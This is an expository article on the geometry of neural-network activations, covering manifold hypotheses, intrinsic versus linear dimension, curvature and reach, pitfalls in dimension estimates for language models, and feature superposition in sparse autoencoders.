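# Whether the internal representations of neural networks lie on low-dimensional manifolds, and how curved these are

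## Activations, manifolds, dimension and curvature

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output through a sequence of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers from the list before it. The list that one layer computes for one input is called an *activation*, or hidden state. In a language model, each layer computes an activation for each token, which is a word or a piece of a word. An activation with d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space, and d is called the *ambient dimension*. A layer's activations for many inputs form a cloud of points in this space.

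Researchers have long suspected that the points in such clouds lie close to a surface, perhaps a curved one, with far fewer dimensions than the space around them. This matters for steering and monitoring models. Some researchers steer models by pushing activations in chosen directions, which can produce activations that no input would produce. Others build monitors that flag an input when its activation lies far from the usual ones.

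The standard example of an activation comes from the transformer, the architecture behind most large language models. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe its running state as a *residual stream*. For each token the stream starts as the token's embedding, a vector that the model looks up in a table with one row per vocabulary entry. Every layer then computes something from the stream and adds the result back in:

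$$h^{(\ell)} = h^{(\ell-1)} + \text{attention output} + \text{MLP output}$$

Attention brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each token's vector separately. Both add their outputs to the residual stream, so the activation at layer ℓ is the embedding plus everything the layers have added so far. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

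Individual coordinates of the residual stream need not mean anything. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole stream, and the weight matrices to match, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Such a rotation changes the coordinates but preserves distances, angles and curvature. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (Maiorca, 2026) gives a related example with five autoencoders (networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it), each trained separately on images of handwritten digits. Flat projections fitted to each network separately show almost the same arrangement of clusters in all five, but reusing the first network's projection on the other four produces a severe mismatch. The shape is much more consistent across the training runs than the coordinates are, which is a good reason to study shape.

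Although each layer adds its output to the residual stream, adding a vector v at an early layer does not shift the late-layer activation by exactly v. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a note from Columbia University's computer science site, explains that every later layer then receives a different input, and its nonlinear parts return a different output. Only experiments can settle how the shifted activation affects later layers.

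### The manifold hypothesis as three claims

A *manifold* is a set that looks like flat space of one fixed dimension near each point. A circle is a one-dimensional manifold because a short arc of it looks like a piece of a line. The surface of a ball is a two-dimensional manifold. A figure eight is not a manifold because its crossing looks like an X no matter how closely you zoom in.

The *manifold hypothesis* began as a claim about data. As Maiorca notes, a colour photograph of 256 by 256 pixels is a point in a space of 196,608 dimensions, yet natural photographs occupy a tiny fraction of that space and vary in far fewer ways, such as pose and lighting. Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan (2013), in *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis*, mention a more exact case in which a large collection of 3-by-3 image patches, each a point in nine dimensions, lies approximately on a two-dimensional surface,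 the Klein bottle. Maiorca's thesis applies the hypothesis to activations.

Freeborn (2024), in *Effective Theory Building and Manifold Learning*, remarks that authors have rarely stated the assumption rigorously. It runs together three claims, each of which needs its own evidence:

- The points lie near some set that is much smaller than the ambient space.
- That set is a manifold.
- The manifold has low dimension and bounded curvature.

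The first claim requires a way to measure "near", and Fefferman and colleagues use the mean squared distance from a random data point to the closest point of the set.

The second claim is a strong one because, as *Manifold Diffusion Geometry* (2024) points out, a manifold has the same whole-number dimension everywhere and cannot branch. Three planes that meet in a line, for example, do not form a manifold. The paper considers the requirement unrealistic for most real data, but adds that this may matter little in practice, since methods that use only small neighbourhoods still work wherever the data look like a manifold locally. Medina, Ness and colleagues (2018), in *Heuristic Framework for Multi-Scale Testing of the Multi-Manifold Hypothesis*, weaken the claim by looking for a collection of manifolds, which they think real data are more likely to lie near than a single one.

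The third claim depends on numerical limits, without which the question "do activations lie on a manifold?" has no yes or no answer. Fefferman and colleagues built an algorithm to test the hypothesis from random samples. They fix four quantities in advance: a dimension k, a maximum volume V, a minimum reach τ (a limit on bending, defined below) and a tolerance ε. The hypothesis holds if the data's mean squared distance to some manifold within those limits is below ε.

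### Two kinds of dimension

*Intrinsic dimension* is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point within a small region of a set. *Measuring the Data* (2025) describes it as the number of independent parameters that describe the data. *Linear dimension* is the number of straight directions needed to contain the set, or most of its variance. A circle has an intrinsic dimension of one, because an angle is enough to locate a point on it, and a linear dimension of two.

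The gap between intrinsic and linear dimension can be much wider, because a curve that keeps turning in new directions has intrinsic dimension 1 but may have a linear dimension in the hundreds. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) describes a mild case in a language model that counts the characters in a line of text. The activations for successive counts follow a curve that ripples through a subspace of several dimensions, far fewer than d. The ripples keep different counts distinguishable, and the small subspace uses few of the available dimensions.

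Variance rarely stops dead after a certain number of directions, so researchers often report a soft count, the *participation ratio*. *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning* (2025) applies it to hidden activations. Take the covariance matrix of the activations. Its eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along a set of perpendicular directions, and

$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

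If n eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the participation ratio is n. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) explains that if one of the n eigenvalues then shrinks a little, the ratio falls to between n − 1 and n. The ratio is 36/18, or 2, for eigenvalues 4, 1 and 1, although the points spread in three directions. It is also 2 for points spaced evenly around a circle, whose intrinsic dimension is 1.

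A participation ratio above the intrinsic dimension may suggest bending, but the ratio can also be below the intrinsic dimension. For example, a flat cloud with one eigenvalue of 100 and a hundred eigenvalues of 1 has an intrinsic dimension of 101 and a participation ratio of about 4. The ratio also cannot exceed the number of samples minus one, so a small sample limits it.

Some authors use "global dimension" to mean linear dimension, while others mean a single intrinsic dimension for a whole data set. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) finds even the division of estimators into local and global unsatisfactory, because one can average local estimates into a global one or run a global method on a small subset. The survey sorts estimators by whether they assume that a small enough neighbourhood is flat. Many do, so curvature can affect their estimates.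 A short arc of a circle looks one-dimensional, but half the circle spreads in two directions, and an estimator that uses too large a neighbourhood can count the bend as an extra dimension.

### Curvature, extrinsic and intrinsic

A curve's curvature is the rate at which its direction turns per unit of length. If T(s) is the unit tangent, the arrow of length 1 that points along the curve at distance s along it from the start, the curvature is |dT/ds|. One trip round a circle of radius R turns the tangent through 2π radians over a length of 2πR, so the curvature is 1/R everywhere. A straight line has curvature 0. For any other curve, the curvature at a point is 1/R, where R is the radius of the circle that fits the curve most tightly there.

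Curvature has units of one over length, so doubling every activation halves every curvature without changing the shape. A curvature value for a network's activations therefore means little unless we know how large the activations are.

All of this concerns *extrinsic* curvature, the bending of a set within the space that contains it. *Intrinsic* curvature is the part that measurements within the set can detect. A sheet of paper rolled into a tube of radius R has extrinsic curvature 1/R around the tube and none along it. Its intrinsic curvature is zero, because rolling doesn't change distances along the paper, and the angles of a triangle drawn on it still add up to 180 degrees. The surface of a ball does have intrinsic curvature, so a sheet of paper can't wrap it without creasing. A triangle that runs from the north pole down to the equator, a quarter of the way round and back up to the pole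 has three right angles, which add up to 270 degrees.

A curve has no intrinsic curvature, since one can straighten it, like a string, without changing lengths along it. So when a paper reports that activations for a count or a date follow a "curved" line, the curvature must be extrinsic. Surfaces can have both kinds, and their curvature depends on direction, which makes it harder to estimate.

Freeborn illustrates manifold learning with the Swiss roll, which, like the paper tube, is a flat sheet bent in three dimensions. It is a strip wound into a spiral, with points at coordinates (t cos t, s, t sin t). Its intrinsic dimension is 2 and its linear dimension is 3. The locally linear embedding algorithm unrolls the strip by writing each point as a weighted sum of its neighbours, then looking for a layout in the plane that keeps those weights.

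The word "extrinsic" has different meanings in different papers. Maiorca uses it for coordinate values and the orientation of axes, which change under rotation, whereas rotation does not change extrinsic curvature.

### Reach, and why the hypothesis needs a bound

The *reach* of a set is the largest distance τ such that every point closer than τ to the set has a unique nearest point on it. *The Data Manifold under the Microscope* (2026) equivalently defines it as the distance from the set to its medial axis, which consists of the points with more than one nearest neighbour on the set. Reach is small when a set bends sharply or nearly touches itself, whereas curvature alone detects only the sharp bending. A circle of radius R has reach R, because its centre is equally far from every point of the circle and any point nearer to the circle has a single closest point. A flat plane has infinite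 reach, and a sharp corner has reach zero.

Fefferman and colleagues also quote a formula by the mathematician Herbert Federer that works directly from pairs of points a and b on the set:

$$\frac{1}{\tau} = \sup_{a,b} \frac{2\,\mathrm{dist}(b, T_a)}{|b-a|^2}$$

Here $T_a$ is the tangent line or plane at a. The formula measures how far b lies from the tangent at a, relative to the separation of a and b. On a circle of radius R, the ratio is 1/R for every pair of points. On a hairpin, it is largest for points that face each other across the gap.

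*Estimating the Reach of a Manifold* (2017) shows that reach equals the smaller of the tightest radius of curvature and half the width of the narrowest bottleneck, where two parts of the set face each other at close range. In the Swiss roll with t running from 5 to 14, the tightest radius of curvature is about 4.9, but neighbouring windings are roughly 6.3 apart, so the bottleneck limits the reach to about 3.1. A lower bound of τ on reach therefore limits curvature to at most 1/τ and also rules out bottlenecks narrower than 2τ.

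Without the bound, the hypothesis would hold for any finite data set, because, as Freeborn points out, a one-dimensional curve can pass through every point if there is no limit on how much it winds. Ghojogh, Karray and Crowley (2022) unintentionally demonstrate this more fully in *On Manifold Hypothesis*. They fit a sphere to each data point and its nearest neighbours, keep only a tiny cap of the sphere around the point, and join the caps with strips of cylinder. They repeat the construction in lower dimensions and conclude that any bounded data set with more points than dimensions lies on submanifolds of every dimension from 1 to d − 1. They present this as support for the manifold hypothesis, but the construction uses no regularity in the data and would work equally well on random noise, so it instead supports the need for a bound.

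A lower bound on reach limits how much of a bounded region a manifold can come close to. If a closed curve inside a disk of radius 1 has a reach of at least 0.1, the strip of width 0.2 around it cannot overlap itself. The strip must also fit inside a disk of radius 1.1, so the curve is at most about 19 units long, and at most about 12% of the unit disk lies within 0.01 of it. Testing whether points lie that close to such a curve could therefore distinguish points that follow a smooth curve from points scattered evenly over the disk. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) uses the same idea in high dimensions, where a large enough reach limits the volume of a manifold inside a cube.

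### Five sets of points under one name

Authors use "representation manifold" for at least five different collections of points.

- The vocabulary embeddings are the rows of the lookup table, one point per token, fixed before the model processes any text. *Manifold Bandits* (2026), in its review of earlier work, cites evidence that these points can have singularities and a local dimension that varies from place to place.
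- One layer's activations over natural data form a much larger cloud. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates intrinsic dimension and curvature for this set, layer by layer, in models of between 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters.
- One class's activations are the part of a layer's cloud that comes from, say, every picture of a dog. Neuroscientists and machine-learning theorists call this an object manifold.
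- The averages for each value of one concept are a handful of points, such as the centre of all "Wednesday" activations and the centres for the other six days. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) joins such centres by smooth interpolation.
- The successive states along one text or video form an ordered path. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) studies paths through a language model's hidden states during reasoning and explicitly contrasts them with static representations. It reports an intrinsic dimension of about 20 to 25 regardless of subject or model size, while the global dimensionality varied a great deal.

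Evidence about one of these sets does not transfer to another. Seven weekday averages fit inside a flat six-dimensional subspace in any model, because there are only seven of them, and averaging has removed all other variation between the sentences. The averages can form a ring even if the layer's full set of activations branches. Each class could lie on its own smooth surface, but if those surfaces cross, the union of the classes may not be a manifold. Singularities in the vocabulary embeddings do not establish what shape the activations have several layers later, after attention has mixed in the context.

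Text raises a further difficulty because its inputs are discrete. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token inputs, a finite number, so the states these inputs produce at a given layer are separate points. Strictly, such a set has intrinsic dimension zero. A surface can only be fitted near the points, as an approximation useful at scales larger than the gaps between them. *eDCF* (2025), a paper on estimating intrinsic dimension, notes that estimators designed for continuous spaces give biased results on discrete data. The gaps matter more for text than for digital images, since there is no token between "Wednesday" and "Thursday". Images are also discrete, but their brightness steps are so small that a slowly turning object traces a nearly continuous path.

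The fitted surface may still describe something real about the computation. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* reports that moving activations along interpolated curves for concepts such as colour and temperature changed the model's answers smoothly and predictably, even though almost certainly no text produces the interpolated points. This is evidence about how later layers respond to such points, but not about how densely real text populates the curve.

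## Local and global dimension of hidden states

A family of closed curves shows exactly how far intrinsic and linear dimension can come apart:

$$x(t) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{m}}\left(\cos t, \sin t, \cos 2t, \sin 2t, \ldots, \cos mt, \sin mt\right)$$

with t running from 0 to 2π. For m = 1 it is the unit circle. Each further frequency adds a pair of coordinates in which the point goes round faster, and dividing by √m keeps every point at distance 1 from the origin. The intrinsic dimension is 1 for every m. If the points are evenly spaced in t, each coordinate has variance 1/(2m) and no two coordinates are correlated. The covariance matrix therefore has 2m equal eigenvalues, and the participation ratio is 2m.

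The point moves along the curve at constant speed, which makes the length and curvature easy to compute:

$$\text{length} = 2\pi\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^m k^2}, \qquad \text{curvature} = \frac{\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum k^4}}{\frac{1}{m}\sum k^2}$$

| m | Intrinsic dimension | Participation ratio | Length | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 6.3 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 | 13.6 | 1.22 |
| 10 | 1 | 20 | 39.0 | 1.31 |
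| 100 | 1 | 200 | 365 | 1.34 |

The curvature never exceeds 3/√5 (about 1.34) and the reach stays above 0.65, however many frequencies we add. The extra linear dimensions come almost entirely from the curve's length. As we add frequencies, the curve bends about as gently as before, but it gets longer and keeps turning in new directions. A wide gap between the two dimensions therefore doesn't imply sharp bending.

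If points are spread evenly through a flat 20-dimensional disc, their local and global dimensions are both 20, because the covariance matrix has 20 equal nonzero eigenvalues and so the participation ratio is 20.

A gap between local and global dimension can't alone establish curvature, because it can arise without any. For example, a set of 51 tiny, flat, two-dimensional discs at equal distances from one another has dimension 2 near any point, but the discs' centres span 50 dimensions. Early work on image classifiers took the gap as a sign of curvature, and *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Earth Representations* (2025) still cites a 2019 paper by Ansuini and colleagues for the claim that data representations occupy a curved manifold.

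### Measurements on language models

Most estimates of intrinsic dimension rely on counting neighbours. In a set of dimension D, the number of points within distance r of a given point grows roughly as r to the power D. Including twice as many neighbours therefore requires multiplying r by 2 on a line, but only by about 1.035 in 20 dimensions. The Levina–Bickel estimator calculates D from the distances to a point's k nearest neighbours.

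*The Geometry of Thought* applied this estimator, with k = 10, to the final layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct (d = 4,096) and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct (d = 8,192). Its text reports intrinsic dimensions of 20 to 25, but its chart of all the results shows 15 to 25. It measured linear dimension by d₉₅, the number of perpendicular directions needed to account for 95% of the variance.

| Subject | Prompts | d₉₅, 8B model | d₉₅, 70B model |
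|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 164 | 115 | 92 |
| Science | 500 | 237 | 235 |
| Law | 5,000 | 501 | 274 |
| Mathematics | 7,473 | 501 | 501 |

The paper presents these as dimensions of reasoning trajectories, but both come from the activation at the last token of each prompt, before the model had generated any reasoning, so they measure how the prompts differ from one another.

The linear dimensions also follow the order of the sample sizes. With 164 prompts, d₉₅ cannot exceed 163 for any model. The value 501 is also suspicious because it appears in three of the eight conditions. In the same three, the paper reports that d₉₅ across prompts is 9.82 times d₉₅ within a single trajectory, which makes the latter 51. A program that computed only 500 and 50 directions, and did not reach 95% of the variance, could well return 501 and 51. The paper mentions no such limit, so this is a guess. If it is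 right, the true starting value of the fall from 501 to 274 in law, which the paper calls "crystallization", is unknown, and d₉₅ may be constant in mathematics only because both models hit the limit.

*Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) reports intrinsic dimensions of 5 to 38 in models with hidden sizes of 768 to 4,096, and suggests that all these networks compress language into spaces of similar dimension. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* also estimates intrinsic dimensions far below the ambient dimension.

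In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) studied trajectories of activations in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B (d = 1,536). They ran the model by always choosing the most likely next token, treated the activations at successive tokens as the path of a dynamical system, and estimated its *correlation dimension*. Let C(ε) be the share of all pairs of points that are less than ε apart. If C(ε) grows as a power of ε, the exponent is the correlation dimension, which can be estimated as the slope of log C(ε) against log ε.

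At the first layer, the trajectories looked much like random vectors, except that repeated tokens produced identical points. At the last layer, the slope was consistent with a low dimension. The model's vocabulary, a fixed set of 151,936 embedding vectors, had a dimension well below that of random vectors and different from those of the trajectories. Jaca and colleagues give no precise dimension, because the value depends on the distance metric, but they conclude that the last-layer trajectories lie on a structured, low-dimensional manifold.

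One result in the same paper makes that conclusion harder to accept. When the model sampled its next token at random, at a temperature of 0.6, the pattern at the last layer broke up. If last-layer activations lay on a low-dimensional surface for any text, they should have stayed on it when the tokens changed. The low dimension may instead be a property of the texts the model writes when it always picks the most likely token. Some of these texts were highly regular, with lists and repeated templates that brought the activations back to similar places.

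### How far the neighbours reach

Inferring a manifold from a low dimension estimate assumes that a point's neighbours are close enough to reveal the shape of the set around it. In *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) tested what those neighbours are. They collected 10,000 passages from Wikipedia, each cut off at a noun, and recorded the activation at that noun in every layer of Qwen3-8B. They varied the number of different nouns from 1 to 10,000 while holding the number of passages fixed. Their estimator, GRIDE, compares the distances to a point's k-th and (k/2)-th neighbours, and they tried values of k from 16 to 512.

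Activations for the same word in different contexts tend to cluster. Suppose a sample of 10,000 passages is divided equally among n nouns, and the dimension is estimated from the distances to each activation's (k/2)-th and k-th nearest neighbours. If k is smaller than 10,000/n, both neighbours can come from the same word's cluster, and the estimate measures how context moves that word's activations around. Once k/2 reaches 10,000/n, both neighbours must belong to other words, and the estimate measures how the words are arranged. With 100 nouns, the change begins at k = 100. In all eight models tested, the estimates changed at the predicted values of k, with no fitted parameters.

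The change can reverse a finding. At k = 128, nouns seemed to have a much higher dimension than prepositions in nearly every layer. But the noun sample had more than 2,600 different words, with roughly 4 passages each, while the preposition sample had about 43, with more than 200 passages each. The noun estimate therefore reflected how different nouns were arranged relative to one another, while the preposition estimate reflected how each preposition varied between passages. When Osman and colleagues gave each class 25 words with 400 passages per word, prepositions had the higher dimension.

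These clusters resemble the 51 discs. They could produce a low local dimension and a high linear dimension without any curved surface, although there could still be curvature within or between them.

Schulte and Rügamer (2026) prove in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* that intrinsic dimension cannot increase from one layer to the next if each layer stretches distances by at most some fixed factor, as most network layers do. Yet estimates of it rise through the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. Schulte and Rügamer conclude that the estimates do not indicate the true dimension, even in relative terms.

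A rise in estimated dimension from one layer to the next may reflect a real change at a coarser scale, even if the dimension under the strict definition, which considers ever smaller neighbourhoods, stays the same. For example, a strip 1 unit long and 0.001 wide looks like a line when the sample points are about 0.01 apart. If a layer widens the strip a thousandfold, it becomes a square and the estimate rises from 1 to 2, although the strip was two-dimensional all along.

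### What the sample size allows

A low estimate is informative only if the same method could have returned a high one. For the correlation dimension there is a simple ceiling, the *Eckmann–Ruelle limit*. N points form about N²/2 pairs, so the smallest share of pairs that C(ε) can register is about 2/N², and the largest is 1. If the slope is D over a tenfold range of distances, C(ε) changes by a factor of 10 to the power D over that range. That factor cannot exceed N²/2, so

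$$D \lesssim 2\log_{10} N$$

*Qualitative dynamics of wavepackets in turbulent jets* (2016) applies the limit to fluid flow and warns against taking a value near that limit as the dimension of the system.

*Chaos in reason* used a context window of 3,096 tokens, so one trajectory has at most 3,096 points and the ceiling on its estimated dimension is about 7. Measuring a dimension of 20 over a tenfold range would take ten billion points. An estimate far below 1,536 is therefore unsurprising. The vocabulary has 151,936 points and a ceiling of about 10.4, so some of the difference in estimated dimension between the vocabulary and the trajectories could come from sample size.

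The maximum possible slope is higher over a narrower range of distances. For 3,096 points, it rises to about 23 if the largest distance is only twice the smallest. A correlation dimension is therefore hard to interpret without the range of distances used to estimate it.

Points that are close in time cause a separate problem, because a densely sampled path has many close pairs simply from moving in small steps. *Estimating fractal dimensions* (Datseris, Kottlarz and colleagues, 2021) excludes these pairs from the count, while the formula in *Chaos in reason* counts every pair. It is unclear how much this matters for text, since activations can jump a long way between tokens.

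Nearest-neighbour estimators do not need the tenfold range, but they are also limited by the shortage of points. If the 5,000 law prompts in *The Geometry of Thought* filled a flat 20-dimensional disc, a ball around the centre would need 73% of the disc's radius to contain 10 of them. For the 164 coding prompts, it would need 87%. A neighbourhood that large spans much of the set, so the estimate gives little information about the shape near a point. Schulte and Rügamer show that the Levina–Bickel estimator, and a variant that uses only the two nearest neighbours, underestimate the true dimension by more as it grows.

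### A control with the same covariance

Even with enough points, a low estimate might only reflect unequal variances. For example, a Gaussian cloud in 4,096 dimensions might have standard deviations of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/4096 along perpendicular directions. Its intrinsic dimension is 4,096, and it has no curved surface or clusters. But in most directions the cloud is far narrower than the gaps between sampled points. With 10,000 samples, the number of points within a given distance of a typical point grows roughly as the 14th power of that distance at around the tenth neighbour, so a nearest-neighbour estimator would return about 14. Ten times as many samples would raise the estimate by only about 5.

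Hidden states may not have exactly this spread of variances, but 14 is close to the values reported for language models. In the three language models that Schulte and Rügamer studied, the estimated dimension rose and fell across layers much as the entropy of the covariance eigenvalues did. This entropy is higher when variance is spread more evenly over many directions. The match is a reason to use a control, though it does not prove that the covariance explains the estimates, since both could change for some other reason.

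The control is a set of points drawn from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance as the activations. It has as many points as the original set, and the same estimator is run on both. For the curve with m = 3, a good estimator would return about 1 for the curve and nearly 6 for the control, which is a six-dimensional cloud. This difference reveals the curve's nonlinear structure. For the flat 20-dimensional disc, the two estimates would be close.

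*Chaos in reason* compares its trajectories with random vectors that are not matched to the covariance of the activations. A flat cloud with most of its variance in a few directions would also differ from such vectors. *The Geometry of Thought* reports no such control.

Faulty dimension estimates have misled researchers who study chaotic systems. Datseris and colleagues recall that such estimates once led others to claim a dimension of about 3 for the whole climate system. In their own tests, one popular method returned "significant" low dimensions for stock-market data. They list comparison with artificial data, known as surrogates, among the best practices for interpreting an estimate.

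A few coordinates of the residual stream can be far larger than the rest, which affects dimension estimates based on the covariance. If the coordinates are uncorrelated, and one has variance 10,000 while the other 4,095 have variance 1, the participation ratio is about 2 but d₉₅ is 3,392. Rescaling every coordinate to the same variance raises the participation ratio to 4,096, but it also changes the distances between points and can change their nearest neighbours. A study should therefore report its results with and without the largest coordinates, and build a separate control for each version.

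If the estimated dimension of the activations is well below that of their control, the activations have some nonlinear structure, but they do not necessarily lie on a smooth surface. Tight clusters of words would also lower the estimate. A stricter control would sample from a separate Gaussian for each word, with that word's own mean and covariance, which would keep the clusters but remove any curved structure inside them. A branching set can have an estimate below both controls without being a manifold. For example, a figure eight has dimension 1 at every point except its crossing, so an average over thousands of points would be close to 1 and would not reveal the crossing.

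## How many features fit into few dimensions

Estimates of the intrinsic dimension of language-model activations rarely exceed a few dozen, but researchers have found far more *features* in them. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as whether a text is in French or mentions a dog. *Representational Capacity* (2026) cites 2024 work that extracted millions of interpretable features from Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model with orders of magnitude fewer dimensions. Both findings can be true because features can share dimensions and only a few need to be active on any one input.

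### Features as directions

The *linear representation hypothesis* states that an activation is approximately a weighted sum of fixed directions, one for each feature:

$$h \approx \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i w_i$$

Here $f_i$ is the value of feature i for the current input (zero if the feature is absent), and $w_i$ is a unit vector in the d-dimensional activation space. Only d directions can be mutually perpendicular, so if a network has more than d features, some of their directions must overlap, which is called *superposition*. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) adds the condition that a single decoder must recover each feature's value to within a stated error. Without that condition, any number of directions in a plane could count as represented features.

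The smallest example stores two features in one dimension, as h = f₁ − f₂. Each feature is independently 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. A decoder that reads a positive h as the first feature and a negative h as the second fails only when both are present. At p = 0.01, it explains 99% of each feature's variance, while the best linear decoder explains 50% at any p.

The number of features in a real model is much less certain than the number of dimensions. Researchers usually extract features with sparse autoencoders (described below), whose designers choose how many directions to learn. Shi and colleagues warn that the autoencoders can split one feature into several. They also cite a 2026 result in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common tests.

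### Nearly perpendicular directions

A short calculation limits how far apart m directions can be. Put the cosines between all pairs of directions into an m-by-m matrix. The diagonal entries are 1, so the eigenvalues add up to m, and at most d of them are nonzero. The sum of all squared cosines equals the sum of squared eigenvalues, which is therefore at least m²/d. Taking away the diagonal leaves at least m(m − d)/d to share among m(m − 1) entries, so the largest cosine, ignoring sign, obeys the *Welch bound*:

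$$\max_{i \neq j} |\langle w_i, w_j \rangle| \ \geq\ \sqrt{\frac{m-d}{d(m-1)}}$$

For a million directions in 4,096 dimensions, the bound is about 0.016. Randomly chosen directions have a typical cosine of 1/√4096, also about 0.016, so their average overlap is barely above the minimum possible. But among the 500 billion pairs, the pair that overlaps most has a cosine of about 0.11, an angle of about 84 degrees.

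Allowing slightly more overlap makes room for vastly more directions. If every cosine may be as large as δ, random choice can produce at least

$$m = e^{d\delta^2/4}$$

directions. With δ = 0.2 and d = 4,096 that is about 6 × 10¹⁷, and doubling d squares it.

Small overlaps can still add up when many features are active. Suppose 20 features each have the value 1, and a decoder measures one of them by projecting the activation onto its direction. Together, the other 19 typically shift the result by about 0.07. If all 19 had the worst cosine and the same sign, they would shift it by 2.1, about twice the signal. Different combinations of features can also produce the same activation, even when the angles between their directions are wide. Three directions in a plane are as spread out as possible at 120 degrees, but they sum to zero, so Shi and colleagues point out that no decoder can distinguish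 "all three equally present" from "none present".

The number of features that fit therefore depends on how many are active at once and on how the network reads them. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) splits the linear representation hypothesis into two claims, that activations are weighted sums of feature directions and that a fixed linear probe can recover each feature's value. If at most k of m features are active, a nonlinear decoder can recover every combination when the number of dimensions, d, is of order k log(m/k). Linear probes need d to be nearly of order k² log m. For k = 20 and a million features, these expressions are about 216 and 5,500, but the theorems leave out constant factors, so they don't settle whether 4,096 dimensions are enough for linear probes. The theorems also cover the worst combination of features, whereas a network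 may only need to do well on typical ones.

Garg and colleagues also show that each feature direction only has to be nearly perpendicular to the *probes* for the other features, not to their directions. Some workable arrangements have highly correlated feature directions.

Computing with superposed features can reduce capacity further. In *The Ball and the Box* (2026), the number of features a layer can handle grows exponentially in d/k. But when the layer has to detect that several features are present together, a poorly chosen bias term reduces that capacity from m features to the fourth root of m, for example from a million to about 32.

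### Why the local dimension can be low

Suppose a network has a million features and exactly 20 are active on each input, with positive values that can vary. For any fixed set of 20 active features, the possible activations fill part of a flat 20-dimensional subspace. Each set gives a different flat piece, and there are about 4 × 10¹⁰¹ sets. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes superposition as involving far fewer active features than neurons, far fewer neurons than features, and far fewer features than sets of active features. Near a typical point, the union of all these pieces has dimension 20, although together they span the whole 4,096-dimensional activation space.

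The union of these pieces is not a manifold. If one of the 20 values falls to zero, the activation reaches the edge of its piece, and any of the 999,981 inactive features could become active next. The pieces meet along that edge like the pages of a book along its spine, so the union does not look like flat space there. Mathematicians call sets of manifold pieces joined in this way stratified spaces. Under superposition, activations can therefore have a low local dimension without lying on one smooth surface.

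The measured dimensions of around 20 don't confirm this, because the estimators could hardly have measured individual pieces. With 10¹⁰¹ possible sets, a sample of 10,000 passages may contain few pairs with the same active features. The estimate would then depend mostly on how the active sets of similar passages overlap. The figure of 20 active features is also only an illustration. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* used sparse autoencoders with 64, 128 or 256 active features per activation, numbers chosen in advance.

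### Why the participation ratio can be low

Sparsity alone does not lower the linear dimension, so a low value needs a separate explanation. A million independent features with random directions and equal variance would fill a 4,096-dimensional space almost evenly, giving a participation ratio of about 4,079.

Unequal variances do. If the covariance eigenvalues are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/4096, the participation ratio is

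$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_{i=1}^{4096} 1/i\right)^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{4096} 1/i^2} \approx \frac{8.895^2}{1.645} \approx 48$$

All 4,096 directions still carry some variance, and about 2,600 of them are needed to account for 95% of it. Differences in how often features occur can produce a similar imbalance. A million features in random directions, where the i-th feature has variance proportional to 1/i, give a participation ratio of about 122. A low ratio shows that a few directions dominate the variance, but the other directions can still represent many rare features.

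### Curved features

So far each feature has been a single direction, which suits properties that are present to some degree. A day of the week or a colour may need more. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) models an activation as the sum of a few low-dimensional features, each of which lies in its own subspace and may trace a manifold with fewer dimensions than that subspace. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* calls its version an *additive mixture of manifolds*:

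$$h = \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i(z_i)$$

S is the small set of active concepts, $z_i$ is the value of concept i, and $\phi_i(z_i)$ is the corresponding point on that concept's manifold. If every manifold is a ray from the origin, the model reduces to the linear representation hypothesis. The paper uses the model because it allows exact definitions, and does not claim that networks satisfy it.

In this model an activation is a sum of points from several manifolds. For a sentence about a cold Wednesday, it would include a point on the temperature curve and a point on the weekday circle. If 20 circles of radius R are active and their planes are perpendicular, the activations form a 20-dimensional surface that spans 40 dimensions. The surface is curved, because changing one concept moves the activation around a circle. The whole activation has length √20 R, and relative to that length the circle bends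 about 4.5 times as sharply as it would alone. As with flat features, the pieces of surface for different sets of active features need not join smoothly.

### Capture, shattering and dilution

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a network trained to rewrite each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions, called *atoms*, from a large learned dictionary. An atom "fires" when its weight is above zero. Because atoms are straight and a concept manifold may be curved, it is unclear what an SAE would learn from such a manifold.

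In the paper, a fixed group of atoms *captures* a manifold if it reproduces every point on the manifold to within a set error and has no more atoms than the number of dimensions the manifold spans. Two atoms could capture a weekday circle by acting as its horizontal and vertical coordinates. In *shattering*, different atoms cover different stretches of the manifold, perhaps one for each day. In *dilution*, the groups overlap, several atoms fire at each point, and there are far more atoms in total than the manifold's dimensions require. An SAE can reconstruct activations well in all three cases.

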